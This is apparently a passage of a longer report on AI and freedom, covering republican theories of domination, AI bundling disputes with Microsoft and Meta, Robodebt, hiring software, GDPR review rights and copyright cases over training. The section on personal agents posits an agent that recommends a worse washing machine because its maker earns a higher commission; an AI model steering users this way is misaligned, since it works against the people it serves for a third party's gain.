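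Carter and Kramer could answer that the company might become harsher, for example under a new owner, so a careful estimate of her risk over a whole career should exceed 1% a year. This is a good answer, and it gives them their own reason to want an appeal body. It doesn't satisfy Pettit, because it still makes unfreedom depend on likelihoods, which are contingent facts. Goldwater observes that Carter and Kramer concede this even for a slave. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, acknowledges that the two definitions might describe the same thing or different things that usually occur together.

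Kramer seems right about the recluse, but most companies are different. They have investors who expect them to use their advantages, and their customers know it. When one company controls someone's income and she can't appeal its decisions, both sides of the debate can agree that she has already lost some freedom, though they will disagree about how much. Neither side has much reason to say that the person planning meals has lost any.

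### Whether any crowd could dominate anyone

Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that Pettit's definition of freedom makes everybody unfree. He imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could overpower him together, though none could alone. The slave does as he pleases only because no two of them decide to stop him, so by Pettit's reasoning they jointly dominate him. By the same reasoning, any group of neighbours who could together overpower a person dominates that person.

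The state can protect you from your neighbours, and Pettit relies on the people to restrain the state by being ready to resist it. Simpson replies that a people strong enough to do that could also crush any individual, so either the state or the people dominate each person. He concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other citizens' virtue, which Pettit had hoped to avoid. If Simpson is right, AI companies may dominate their users, but we learn little from saying so, because users' neighbours dominate them too.

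Lovett and Pettit answer with the case of a woman who jogs through a park. Many pairs of local residents are strong enough to overpower her, but a random pair can't yet act as a team, even if both would like to, because neither knows what the other wants and they have no plan. A group dominates someone only if its members would recognise a shared wish to interfere and have an obvious way to act on it. White customers in an early 20th-century café in the American South met that condition. Each knew that the others would help throw out a Black customer, so they dominated him even if they let him drink his coffee.

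Simpson's objection hardly affects the case of a single company. Lovett and Pettit treat a corporation as an agent in its own right because it has procedures for making decisions and getting its staff to carry them out. Several companies acting together are more like the masters Simpson describes. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could agree to refuse someone service far more easily than two strangers in a park could plan an attack, because they are few and watch each other closely. Antitrust law helps make such an agreement risky. The exemption that AI companies have sought would weaken that protection even if safety were their only motive.

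The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), which Carter himself wrote and revised in June 2026, calls the reply about teams somewhat ad hoc and notes that large enough groups would still qualify. It also describes a newer reply from Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett. In a patriarchal society, news that a particular husband is kind changes how others treat his wife. For example, an employer may now offer her a job. In a society that expects husbands not to interfere, the same news changes nothing. Ingham and Lovett say we can ignore the possibility of a cruel husband only in the second society, so the wife is free only there.

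Critics object that "nothing would change" means only that interference is already very unlikely, which brings back Carter and Kramer's standard. They also give the example of a husband who has unlimited power to keep his wife at home while she is too ill to want to leave. Learning that he is kind would change nothing, yet they argue that republicans ought to say he dominates her. Carter thinks the dispute remains open. Moen (2023) argues in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* that the republican demand for protection is too vague to settle whether anyone could meet it.

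Even if the test fails as a definition, it suggests something to measure. Suppose the courier's bank learned that the company would never close her account unfairly. If the bank would then offer her a cheaper loan, the company's unused power is already costing her money.

### An argument from common goods

On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter setting out church teaching) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Vatican published it ten days later. The signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour and capital, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

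Leo's encyclical offers an argument that doesn't depend on the concept of domination, which he has discussed elsewhere. Catholic teaching holds that the goods of the earth exist for everyone. It accepts private property but expects owners to respect that purpose. In paragraph 67, Leo includes algorithms, platforms and data among these goods. In paragraphs 68 to 72, he turns to subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect. Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* reprints his statement that communities must not become "passive recipients of decisions made elsewhere". He wants them to help oversee AI, especially where it affects public goods and fundamental rights. He also asks the world to "disarm" AI, by which he means giving up the race for stronger algorithms and larger datasets in pursuit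 of commercial or geopolitical dominance.

Leo can therefore object to a company that would never hurt anyone. If it keeps a common good to itself, or settles questions that a community could have settled, it does wrong now, whatever it might do later. The weak point is his comparison with the goods of the earth, because nobody made the land, whereas companies spent billions of dollars making their models. The comparison works better for data, which millions of people produced. A reader who rejects the religious premise would need another reason to think a privately built algorithm should benefit everyone.

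### Three hard cases

An online marketplace might rank its sellers fairly but be able to change the ranking overnight. Pettit would say that it dominates sellers who depend on those sales for their living and have no protection against a change, even though its current ranking is fair. A rule requiring notice and an independent appeal might change his verdict. Carter and Kramer would ask how likely a change is and whether sellers already avoid annoying the owner. Leo could approve of the fair results and still object that the sellers had no part in choosing the ranking criteria. He and Pettit could disagree about a marketplace that consults its sellers generously but keeps the right to stop, which Pettit would consider kinder but still dominating.

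An open-weight model on one's own computer is the easiest of the three for Pettit. Its maker can't withdraw it or change it to suit a later purpose, and can't read what the user types unless the software around it sends data back. The maker could still have trained it to mislead people, which would be interference. The user will also eventually need a new chip, so some dependence remains. By Leo's principles, the arrangement helps by bringing decisions closer to the person they affect, but it does nothing for people who can't afford the computer, and the user had no say in how the company trained the model.

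An elected government that licenses AI interferes openly, because it stops people from building or selling systems without permission. Defenders of negative liberty count that as a loss, though the licence may prevent larger ones. Republicans ask whether citizens control the government's power, and they require more than an election. Officials must give reasons that the public can examine, everyone must have an equal opportunity to object, and an impartial body must hear the objections. A fairly elected minister who could refuse a licence without explanation would still dominate applicants. Leo's principle of subsidiarity raises the separate question of whether the decision belongs with a national government at all. A school could decide whether pupils use a chatbot in class, but it could not contain a model capable of harming people across the country, so a national licence is easier to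 defend for that danger.

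## Freedom to refuse AI and to contest its decisions

Many people have no choice about the AI they encounter at work, in their software or at a public office, whereas a school may be able to decide whether its pupils use a chatbot. Critics describe three problems as a loss of this freedom. Some people can't refuse AI because a company has built it into something they need. Some ask an AI system to search and choose for them, and its maker influences what they see. Others never use an AI system themselves, but an employer or a government agency uses one to judge them.

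A person's choice is more or less free if she has a real alternative, can afford it, knows about it, and can object when something goes wrong. How much each condition matters depends on the problem. Someone who doesn't want an AI feature mainly needs the seller to offer a version without it and to tell her that version exists. Someone who shops through an AI agent needs to know whose interests affect its choices and be able to switch to another. If an agency cuts a person's benefits, she can't switch to another agency, so she depends almost entirely on her means of objecting.

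### Refusing AI in products people already use

The best-documented dispute concerns Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. In October 2024 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the plans it sells to Australian households. It announced that the annual price would rise from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan. Microsoft sent subscribers two emails about the change. Both explained that they could cancel, but neither mentioned the "Classic" plan, which kept the old features and price without Copilot. Subscribers could find that plan only by opening their account settings, selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page.

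In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million customers (*Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*). If all of them had annual plans and paid the higher price for a year, the price increase would have cost them a total of between A$108 million and A$135 million. The ACCC also argued that the Office programs are essential to many people and have few substitutes, so subscribers would be unlikely to click "cancel" just to see what happened.

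Microsoft admits that the emails didn't mention the Classic plan. It argues that software subscribers pay for continual improvement and that Copilot was simply the latest improvement, according to the law firm Maddocks in *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026). Microsoft calls the Classic plan a "retention offer", meaning a deal reserved for customers who are about to leave, and notes that it mentioned the plan in a January 2025 blog post. Maddocks expects the company to struggle to persuade the court, because an email that sets out a customer's choices but omits the cheapest can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The court had not ruled by July 2026. After the regulator sued, Microsoft offered customers the Classic plan with a refund, as iTnews reported in *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*.

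Two European regulators have since opened their own inquiries. Italy's is examining whether the price rise was an unfair commercial practice, according to Clubic's *Microsoft sous enquête en Italie pour avoir augmenté le prix* (2026). In *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority is examining whether Microsoft made clear the difference between a Personal plan with Copilot, at £84.99 a year, and one without, at £59.99.

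According to the regulator, Australian subscribers had an affordable alternative but didn't know about it. One more sentence in each email would have told them. They could also turn Copilot off from January 2025, so they mostly stood to lose money. A harder problem will arise when Microsoft discontinues the Classic plan, as it says it eventually will. People who don't want to pay for AI will then have to give up Office as well.

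WhatsApp users are already closer to that position. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, placed its assistant Meta AI prominently in the app, and Italy's competition authority opened a case. In October 2025 Meta also barred rival general-purpose assistants, such as OpenAI's, from the interface businesses use to exchange messages with WhatsApp users. The Italian authority suspended the ban while it investigated. It closed its case in June 2026 because the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, had extended its own investigation to Italy, according to Radiocor's *Meta*, an Italian wire report.

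The Commission had begun investigating in December 2025. Its provisional view is that WhatsApp has dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023 and that Meta abused this position, Radiocor reported. In March 2026 Meta readmitted its rivals but charged them a fee that the Commission considered too high for them to stay in business. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta said it would appeal. According to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026), it complained that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid service for free. That complaint about who benefits is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the charge that Meta shut out rivals. Meta also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp to reach people,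 but the Commission rejected this argument, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Britain's competition authority opened a similar investigation on 9 December 2026. Meta had launched its personal agent, Muse, in WhatsApp in the UK a month earlier and had moved to keep competing agents out. Meta replied that people can find AI in app stores, on websites and on their devices, according to AP's *Meta faces a UK investigation into restrictions for third-party AI agents* (2026).

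Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the European Commission's June order to Meta preserves Europeans' freedom to choose which assistant they use on WhatsApp (Dell'Omodarme, 2026, *La Commissione Europea ordina a Meta di ripristinare l'accesso a WhatsApp*). It does, but it does nothing for people who want WhatsApp without an assistant. They can ignore Meta AI, or leave and lose touch with everyone who stays. Competition law is good at keeping a market open to sellers, but it does less for customers who don't want any of the products.

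The dispute over Google's AI summaries is about whether websites can refuse to have their articles used in them. Google's AI Overviews appear above the usual links, and its AI Mode replaces the list of links with a conversation. Publishers say that people read the summaries instead of visiting their sites. They could keep their pages out of Google entirely, but they depend on it for readers. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025, and it was still open in late October 2026, when five French publishers' groups complained that they had no "effective control" over the use of their content. Rijo (2026) noted in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the groups published no figures on lost traffic.

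Google offers publishers a way to opt out of its AI search features. Over the summer the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire to find out how well it works, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026). Turkey's competition board went further on 8 October 2026 with an interim order that Google must let news sites leave the AI features and still appear in search, according to *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). The order addresses what publishers lose by refusing, which matters most here because few news sites could accept an opt-out that also made them hard to find. It does not help readers who would rather see only links.

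### Being steered by a personal agent

Most people who use a personal AI agent chose to. By late 2026 all the large American AI companies sold one, under names such as Muse, Dots and Copilot. Colville (2026) writes in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that each company wants its agent to be the single service through which people shop, book travel, read the news and deal with the government. The article summarises *New Gateway, Same Gatekeepers*, a report from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

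Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a washing machine for up to $600.

1. The agent turns the request into criteria and adds some that the user didn't mention, such as quick delivery.
2. It searches the shops it can reach. Some shops block agents, and others have a deal with the agent's maker.
3. It ranks what it finds by a method that the user can't inspect.
4. It shows her three machines, or only one.
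5. It pays with her stored card and remembers the purchase, which affects how it interprets her next request.

If shops sell 400 such machines, the agent might reach 150 of them, find 30 that meet its criteria and show three. The user chooses freely among the three and never hears of the other 397. The artist and researcher Anaïs Daly writes in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (2026) that people can be free to pick from what is on a screen and still have "very little influence over who decides which options appear there".

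Users want an agent to narrow the options so that they don't have to compare 400 washing machines themselves. This becomes a problem when the income of the agent's maker affects what the agent leaves out. Say two machines each cost $600, and machine A is worth $20 more to the user than machine B. A's seller pays the agent's maker a 2% commission, or $12, while B's seller pays 8%, or $48. If the agent recommends B, the user loses $20 and the agent's maker gains $36. Over ten million such purchases, the maker would earn an extra $360 million, and no single user would lose enough to notice. A user could catch it only by repeating the search herself.

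Colville lists other ways a dominant company could profit. It could charge merchants excessive commissions, favour advertisers and partners, or help sellers charge customers different prices, because it would know from their messages and past purchases how much they are each likely to pay. Colville also warns of a political danger, since whoever controls the agent can influence which news people see and could threaten to cut off their access to essential services.

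Nearly all of this is forecast. Colville describes what a dominant company could do and thinks abuse is likely, but doesn't report any maker of a personal agent selling places in its rankings. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, a report on the EU's Digital Markets Act, distinguishes two risks. The nearer risk is that companies whose platforms agents rely on will shut out other companies' agents. The more distant one is that agents will become so important that their makers can steer demand. Meta's ban on rival assistants is evidence of the nearer risk.

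There is also good evidence that a search engine, an older kind of gatekeeper, has steered people. In July 2026 the European Commission decided in *Case DMA.100193* that Google Search ranks Google's own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than competitors'. The fine was €460 million, or 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, and the finding didn't cover AI summaries (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*). A company could do this more easily with an agent that returns a single answer than with a list of links, which the user can scroll down.

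How AI companies treat their users depends partly on competition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold over 84% of the market for agents, according to a French competition authority opinion described in PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. Even if the three had equal shares, the concentration index would be at least 2,350, well above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. But the opinion is advisory and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. A white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) stresses that rivalry among AI assistants is intense, and three companies competing for users may treat them well.

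Colville agrees that the danger is much smaller if people can easily change agents, so the disagreement is largely about how hard it is to switch. Switching is easy with a chatbot but probably harder with an agent that holds a user's card details, several years of purchase history and the passwords to her accounts. Colville also counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around their assistants. Many of these products direct people to the same company's other services.

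A rival agent may therefore need more than a place in an app store. In April 2026 the European Commission drafted rules that would require Google to let competing assistants on Android phones start as easily as its own, see the same context, act inside other apps and use the phone's built-in AI resources. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, calls the draft well targeted. Opening a phone this way also gives more companies access to what is on it, so a user who gains a real alternative may have to trust more companies with private information.

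Sally Hubbard makes a more modest demand in *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, another 2026 report from the Open Markets Institute. She argues that lawmakers should ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when they don't. A notice about commissions would give the buyer of the washing machine the information she lacks, but it would help her much less if every other agent took commissions too.

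### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The scheme compared these reports with tax office records, which showed only annual income, and people were asked to explain any mismatch. If they didn't, or couldn't find old payslips, the software divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight.

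This goes wrong for anyone whose income varies. Take a woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, earns nothing for 13 fortnights and claims benefits. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The software concludes that she should have received A$400 less in each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work:

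13 × 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$5,200

She owes nothing, because she reported her income correctly throughout.

Officials had sometimes averaged incomes by hand before, but they had checked the cases and handled about 20,000 a year, while the automated scheme reached about 20,000 a week. Approving a settlement in 2021, Federal Court Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. The government refunded the money, paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after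 receiving debt notices.

People who received a notice had a right to object, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings of that kind, so the department cancelled the debts in those cases and kept sending notices to everyone else. Averaging stopped in November 2019, the same month the government conceded in the Federal Court that it had no legal basis for a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato. An individual right of appeal can correct one decision without changing the method used to make hundreds of thousands of others.

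Robodebt, which critics of AI often cite, relied on a division by 26. The software didn't learn from data or make predictions. The scheme would have been just as unlawful if clerks had done the sums, and a law restricting machine learning wouldn't have stopped it. But automation allowed the sums to be done at a speed clerks couldn't match, and it removed the clerks, some of whom would have noticed that the woman in the example was out of work.

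Robodebt is better described as a harm of automation than of AI. It is strong evidence of how an institution can behave when software lets it accuse people without looking at their files, and an agency with a modern AI system could behave the same way. It is weak evidence, though, of how accurate such a system would be. A learned model might well have recognised the pattern of a seasonal job and made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes would have been harder to challenge. Once welfare lawyers understood how Robodebt worked, they could explain the error to a judge in two sentences, whereas few people could do that for a model with billions of parameters.

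### Hiring software and Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against Workday, an American company whose software many employers use to handle job applications, concerns AI in the stricter sense. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 Mobley sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability.

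Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, let most of the case continue. She reasoned that if employers let Workday's software reject candidates for them, Workday may be acting as their legal agent, and anti-discrimination law applies to agents as well as employers. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

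A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, but that helps less if other employers use the same tool. Suppose ten employers each have a 50% chance of wrongly screening out a good candidate. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). If all ten use one tool that judges her the same way each time, the chance is 50%. Each employer is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, half of the good candidates can't get an interview with any of the ten. Computer scientists call this reliance on a single tool algorithmic monoculture. How far it applies to Workday is unclear, because employers can set up its tools differently.

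Applicants also rarely know why they failed, or whether a person read their application. Mobley inferred that software had rejected him partly from the time the email arrived. Applicants can sue to find out, but a lawsuit is expensive and slow (Mobley's has lasted three years), so it is a poor substitute for an answer from the employer.

### The right to human review in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement.

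An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if she explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards for her interests. In the first two cases she can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she is also entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to her data.

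Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, such a decision still counts as automated unless the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it and considers all the relevant information.

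Human review of an automated decision can be nominal. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months after an algorithm flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor signed every rejection, but could not have read a medical file in that time. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. Even a reviewer with more time may defer to the software, because people tend to trust an AI's answer too much, and because overruling it takes effort and can lead to blame if the software is right.

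Courts have begun to look beyond whether a human formally made the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's role was little more than symbolic and that Article 22 of the GDPR applied. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a company like Workday if its European customers relied as heavily on its scores.

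Article 22 still puts much of the burden on the person affected. She has to know that software was involved, object in time and make a case, and many of the people whom agencies and employers judge this way have little time or money. Even then, she may be no better off if the reviewer agrees with the software. The right works best as a check on individual mistakes, but ending Robodebt required someone with the power to stop the whole scheme.

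### What voluntary use shows

More than a billion people now use AI, most of them by choice. Defenders of the industry can fairly question whether a product that so many people choose is making them less free. They can add that it gives people options they never had. Since 2023, blind people have been able to photograph a letter or a food packet with the app Be My Eyes and have an AI model describe it, at any hour and without asking a stranger. People losing their speech to illness can keep a synthetic copy of their voice. AI can also help people contest decisions, because someone who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to explain a debt notice and draft an appeal.

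This is the best evidence against any general claim that AI takes freedom away. People who keep using a product they could easily give up probably benefit from it, and they usually know their own needs better than a critic does. A critic who wants to restrict chatbots to protect people's agency has to justify making blind users wait for help again.

But some figures for AI use include people who hardly chose to use it. According to the Pew surveys, many more Americans see AI summaries in search results than use chatbots. Households whose Office plans renewed automatically have Copilot whether or not they wanted it. Counting only people who open an AI product on purpose would better show how many want one.

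Even deliberate use of AI shows only that a person prefers it to her current alternatives, and other people's use can make those alternatives worse. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) measured this effect for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students stayed on it. Although they used it voluntarily, they would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. The same isn't necessarily true of AI, since a blind person's use of an image describer doesn't depend on who else has one. It is more plausible for job applications. Once most applicants use AI to write dozens of letters a week, an applicant who writes her own falls behind, and employers start using software to sort the applications.

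People's use of a product is also weak evidence about whether they were steered, because the person who bought machine B was satisfied with it. It is no evidence about people like Mobley and Amato, who weren't the customers. Employers chose Workday's software, and the Australian government chose to average incomes. A person can also use a chatbot every day and vote against a data centre in her town without contradicting herself, since liking a service doesn't commit her to supporting everything its owner does.

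Disabled people have reasons to agree with both sides. Mobley alleges in his lawsuit that hiring software screens out applicants with disabilities, some of whom may use AI to write their applications. A blind person who relies on one company's model to read her post depends much less on her neighbours. But she would lose more than most users if the company withdrew the model or raised its price, and Pettit would say the company dominates her until she has some protection against that.

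## Ownership of creative work used by AI and made with it

A novelist can choose not to use a chatbot, but she can't easily stop a company from training one on her novels. Creators who object to this ask whether the law allows a company to train a model on their work without their consent, and who owns what people then make with the model. Many also worry that AI-generated books, pictures and songs will displace the people whose work trained the models. Even if courts made companies pay for every picture they train on, illustrators could still lose commissions to those models.

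### The four fair-use factors

In the United States, copying a whole book without permission normally infringes its copyright, and developers make such copies when they assemble training data. Their main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the copier does something new with the work, which they call a "transformative" use, or merely replaces it. They also ask whether the copier did it for profit.
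2. The nature of the work. A novel gets more protection than a list of facts.
3. How much of the work the copier took.
4. The effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

Courts have no formula for combining the four fair use factors. The first and fourth have played the largest part in the AI cases so far, according to Ohio State University Libraries. The Google Books case shows how the factors interact. Google had scanned millions of books so that people could search them, and in 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that this was fair use. Google copied every page, but users saw only short snippets, which were no substitute for the book.

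The US Department of Justice relied heavily on that case when it sided with OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026). It argued that the first factor favours the developer because a newspaper publishes an article to inform its readers, whereas a developer copies the article so that a model can learn patterns in language. The department thought the second factor mattered little. On the third, it conceded that developers copy entire works but replied that training shows none of them to the public. On the fourth, it argued that nobody reads a training copy instead of buying a newspaper.

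The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, disputes most of this. It denies that training is transformative and adds that a transformative use can still be unfair. It relies on a 2023 Supreme Court ruling about Andy Warhol, who had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Warhol Foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine, and Goldsmith also licensed her photographs to magazines. The Court found that the two pictures served much the same purpose, and that Warhol's distinctive style didn't excuse the copying. Publishers can similarly argue that a chatbot serves the same purpose as their articles when it answers questions about today's news. Their argument is much weaker when someone uses the same model to edit an email.

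### Bartz v. Anthropic and the price of piracy

The first major ruling on a language model came in June 2025, in a lawsuit against Anthropic by the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors. The company had bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, called training "transformative—spectacularly so" and ruled it fair use, noting that the authors did not claim that Anthropic's model gave users copies of their books. He also ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

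Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to AP (2026). She rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers' share too large, TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reported. The settlement covers just over 482,000 books:

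$1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,000 ≈ $3,112 per book

That payment is before legal fees and costs. Each 10% of the fund spent on them reduces it by about $311, and an author who splits the money equally with her publisher gets half of what remains. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books.

American law sets damages for registered works at a minimum of $750 each in most cases, and at up to $150,000 each if the infringement was wilful. Anthropic's settlement is about four times the minimum per work. At the maximum, the company would have owed $72 billion, which helps explain why it settled.

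The payment compensates authors for piracy, not for the use of their books in training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys a second-hand copy of a novel for $10 and scans it for training owes the author nothing. The case produced the largest copyright payment in history, but creators who wanted control over training lost on that point.

### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for the AI developer in a similar case, which 13 authors had brought against Meta. But he wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The authors had offered almost no evidence for the argument he found most promising, and the law professor Contreras (2026) summarises the result as fair use "due to poor lawyering".

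That argument is known as market dilution. Suppose readers buy a million romance novels a year, 1,000 copies each of 1,000 titles. If AI adds 4,000 titles and readers buy no more novels than before, average sales fall to 200 copies. None of the new novels copies a sentence from the old ones, but the AI company copied the old ones to build the model that wrote the new ones. Chhabria would count the lost sales under the fourth factor. He expected dilution to hurt ordinary genre novels more than books by famous authors.

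IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) reported that the Justice Department calls this reasoning "deeply flawed". Copyright protects an author's particular expression, not a genre such as romance. The department argues that rival novels that copy nothing protected are ordinary competition, no matter how many there are.

In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) raises a different objection, that individual rights are "a poor fit" for such collective harms. Copyright belongs to individual authors. If a company trained a model on a million novels, leaving one out would hardly change what the model can write, so that novelist's sales would fall just as far. Her claim that copying her book hurt her market is therefore weak, even if novelists as a group lose most of their income. But the same reasoning would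 excuse anyone who takes a little from each of many people, so it is a better argument for a collective remedy than for no remedy. Sag also accepts that some indirect substitution could count as harm in the right case.

Rights holders also claim market harm from lost licence fees. Alsup and Chhabria both rejected this argument as circular, because an author has lost a fee only if she had a right to charge one. The Copyright Alliance answers that companies already pay. OpenAI made deals with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023, and Amazon made one with the *New York Times* in 2025. Sag replies that companies buy some of these licences to get access to material and others to avoid a lawsuit, so the deals don't prove that a general market for training rights exists. The deals show that a company can negotiate with a large publisher, but they are weaker evidence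 that it could negotiate with the millions of people who have written something online.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

In the first appeals court ruling on AI training, however, the Third Circuit in Philadelphia ruled for Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, against a startup called Ross Intelligence. The court issued the decision on 29 September 2026.

Three computer science students from Toronto had founded Ross to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from judges' opinions. The opinions have no copyright. To teach its software which passages answered which questions, Ross hired a company to write about 25,000 memos, each with a question and several passages rated from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law that its editors write. The trial judge found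 that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's. It advertised itself as a direct competitor at similar prices, and some law firms had switched to it. The court also pointed out that Ross's AI was not generative, meaning that it only returned existing text.

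Supporters of both sides expect the ruling to matter beyond legal research. Madigan (2026) makes the case for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, a group of writers that favours broad fair use, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied the "merger" doctrine. Under that doctrine, nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways, and there are a limited number of ways to summarise a rule of law.

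The Ross decision poses the greatest risk to a company that trains on a competitor's product in order to replace it. A general chatbot is different because most of its uses have nothing to do with any one book. But a feature that summarises the news for people who would otherwise read a newspaper looks much more like Ross.

### The OpenAI cases in New York

The next big decision is up to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 the federal courts combined these with similar cases. Both sides have asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on 6 November 2026. He had not ruled by mid-November.

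Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. If each work counted separately at the $750 minimum, damages would be $8.1 billion.

The government's support may help OpenAI, but it is only advice, as Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) notes. The Third Circuit's decision doesn't bind Stein either, because his court is in another circuit, but the Google Books ruling does. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm that represents OpenAI, sees a consensus forming among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. Alsup and Chhabria agreed on that but disagreed about how heavily it should weigh against harm to the market, and Stein will have to side with one of them or find another approach.

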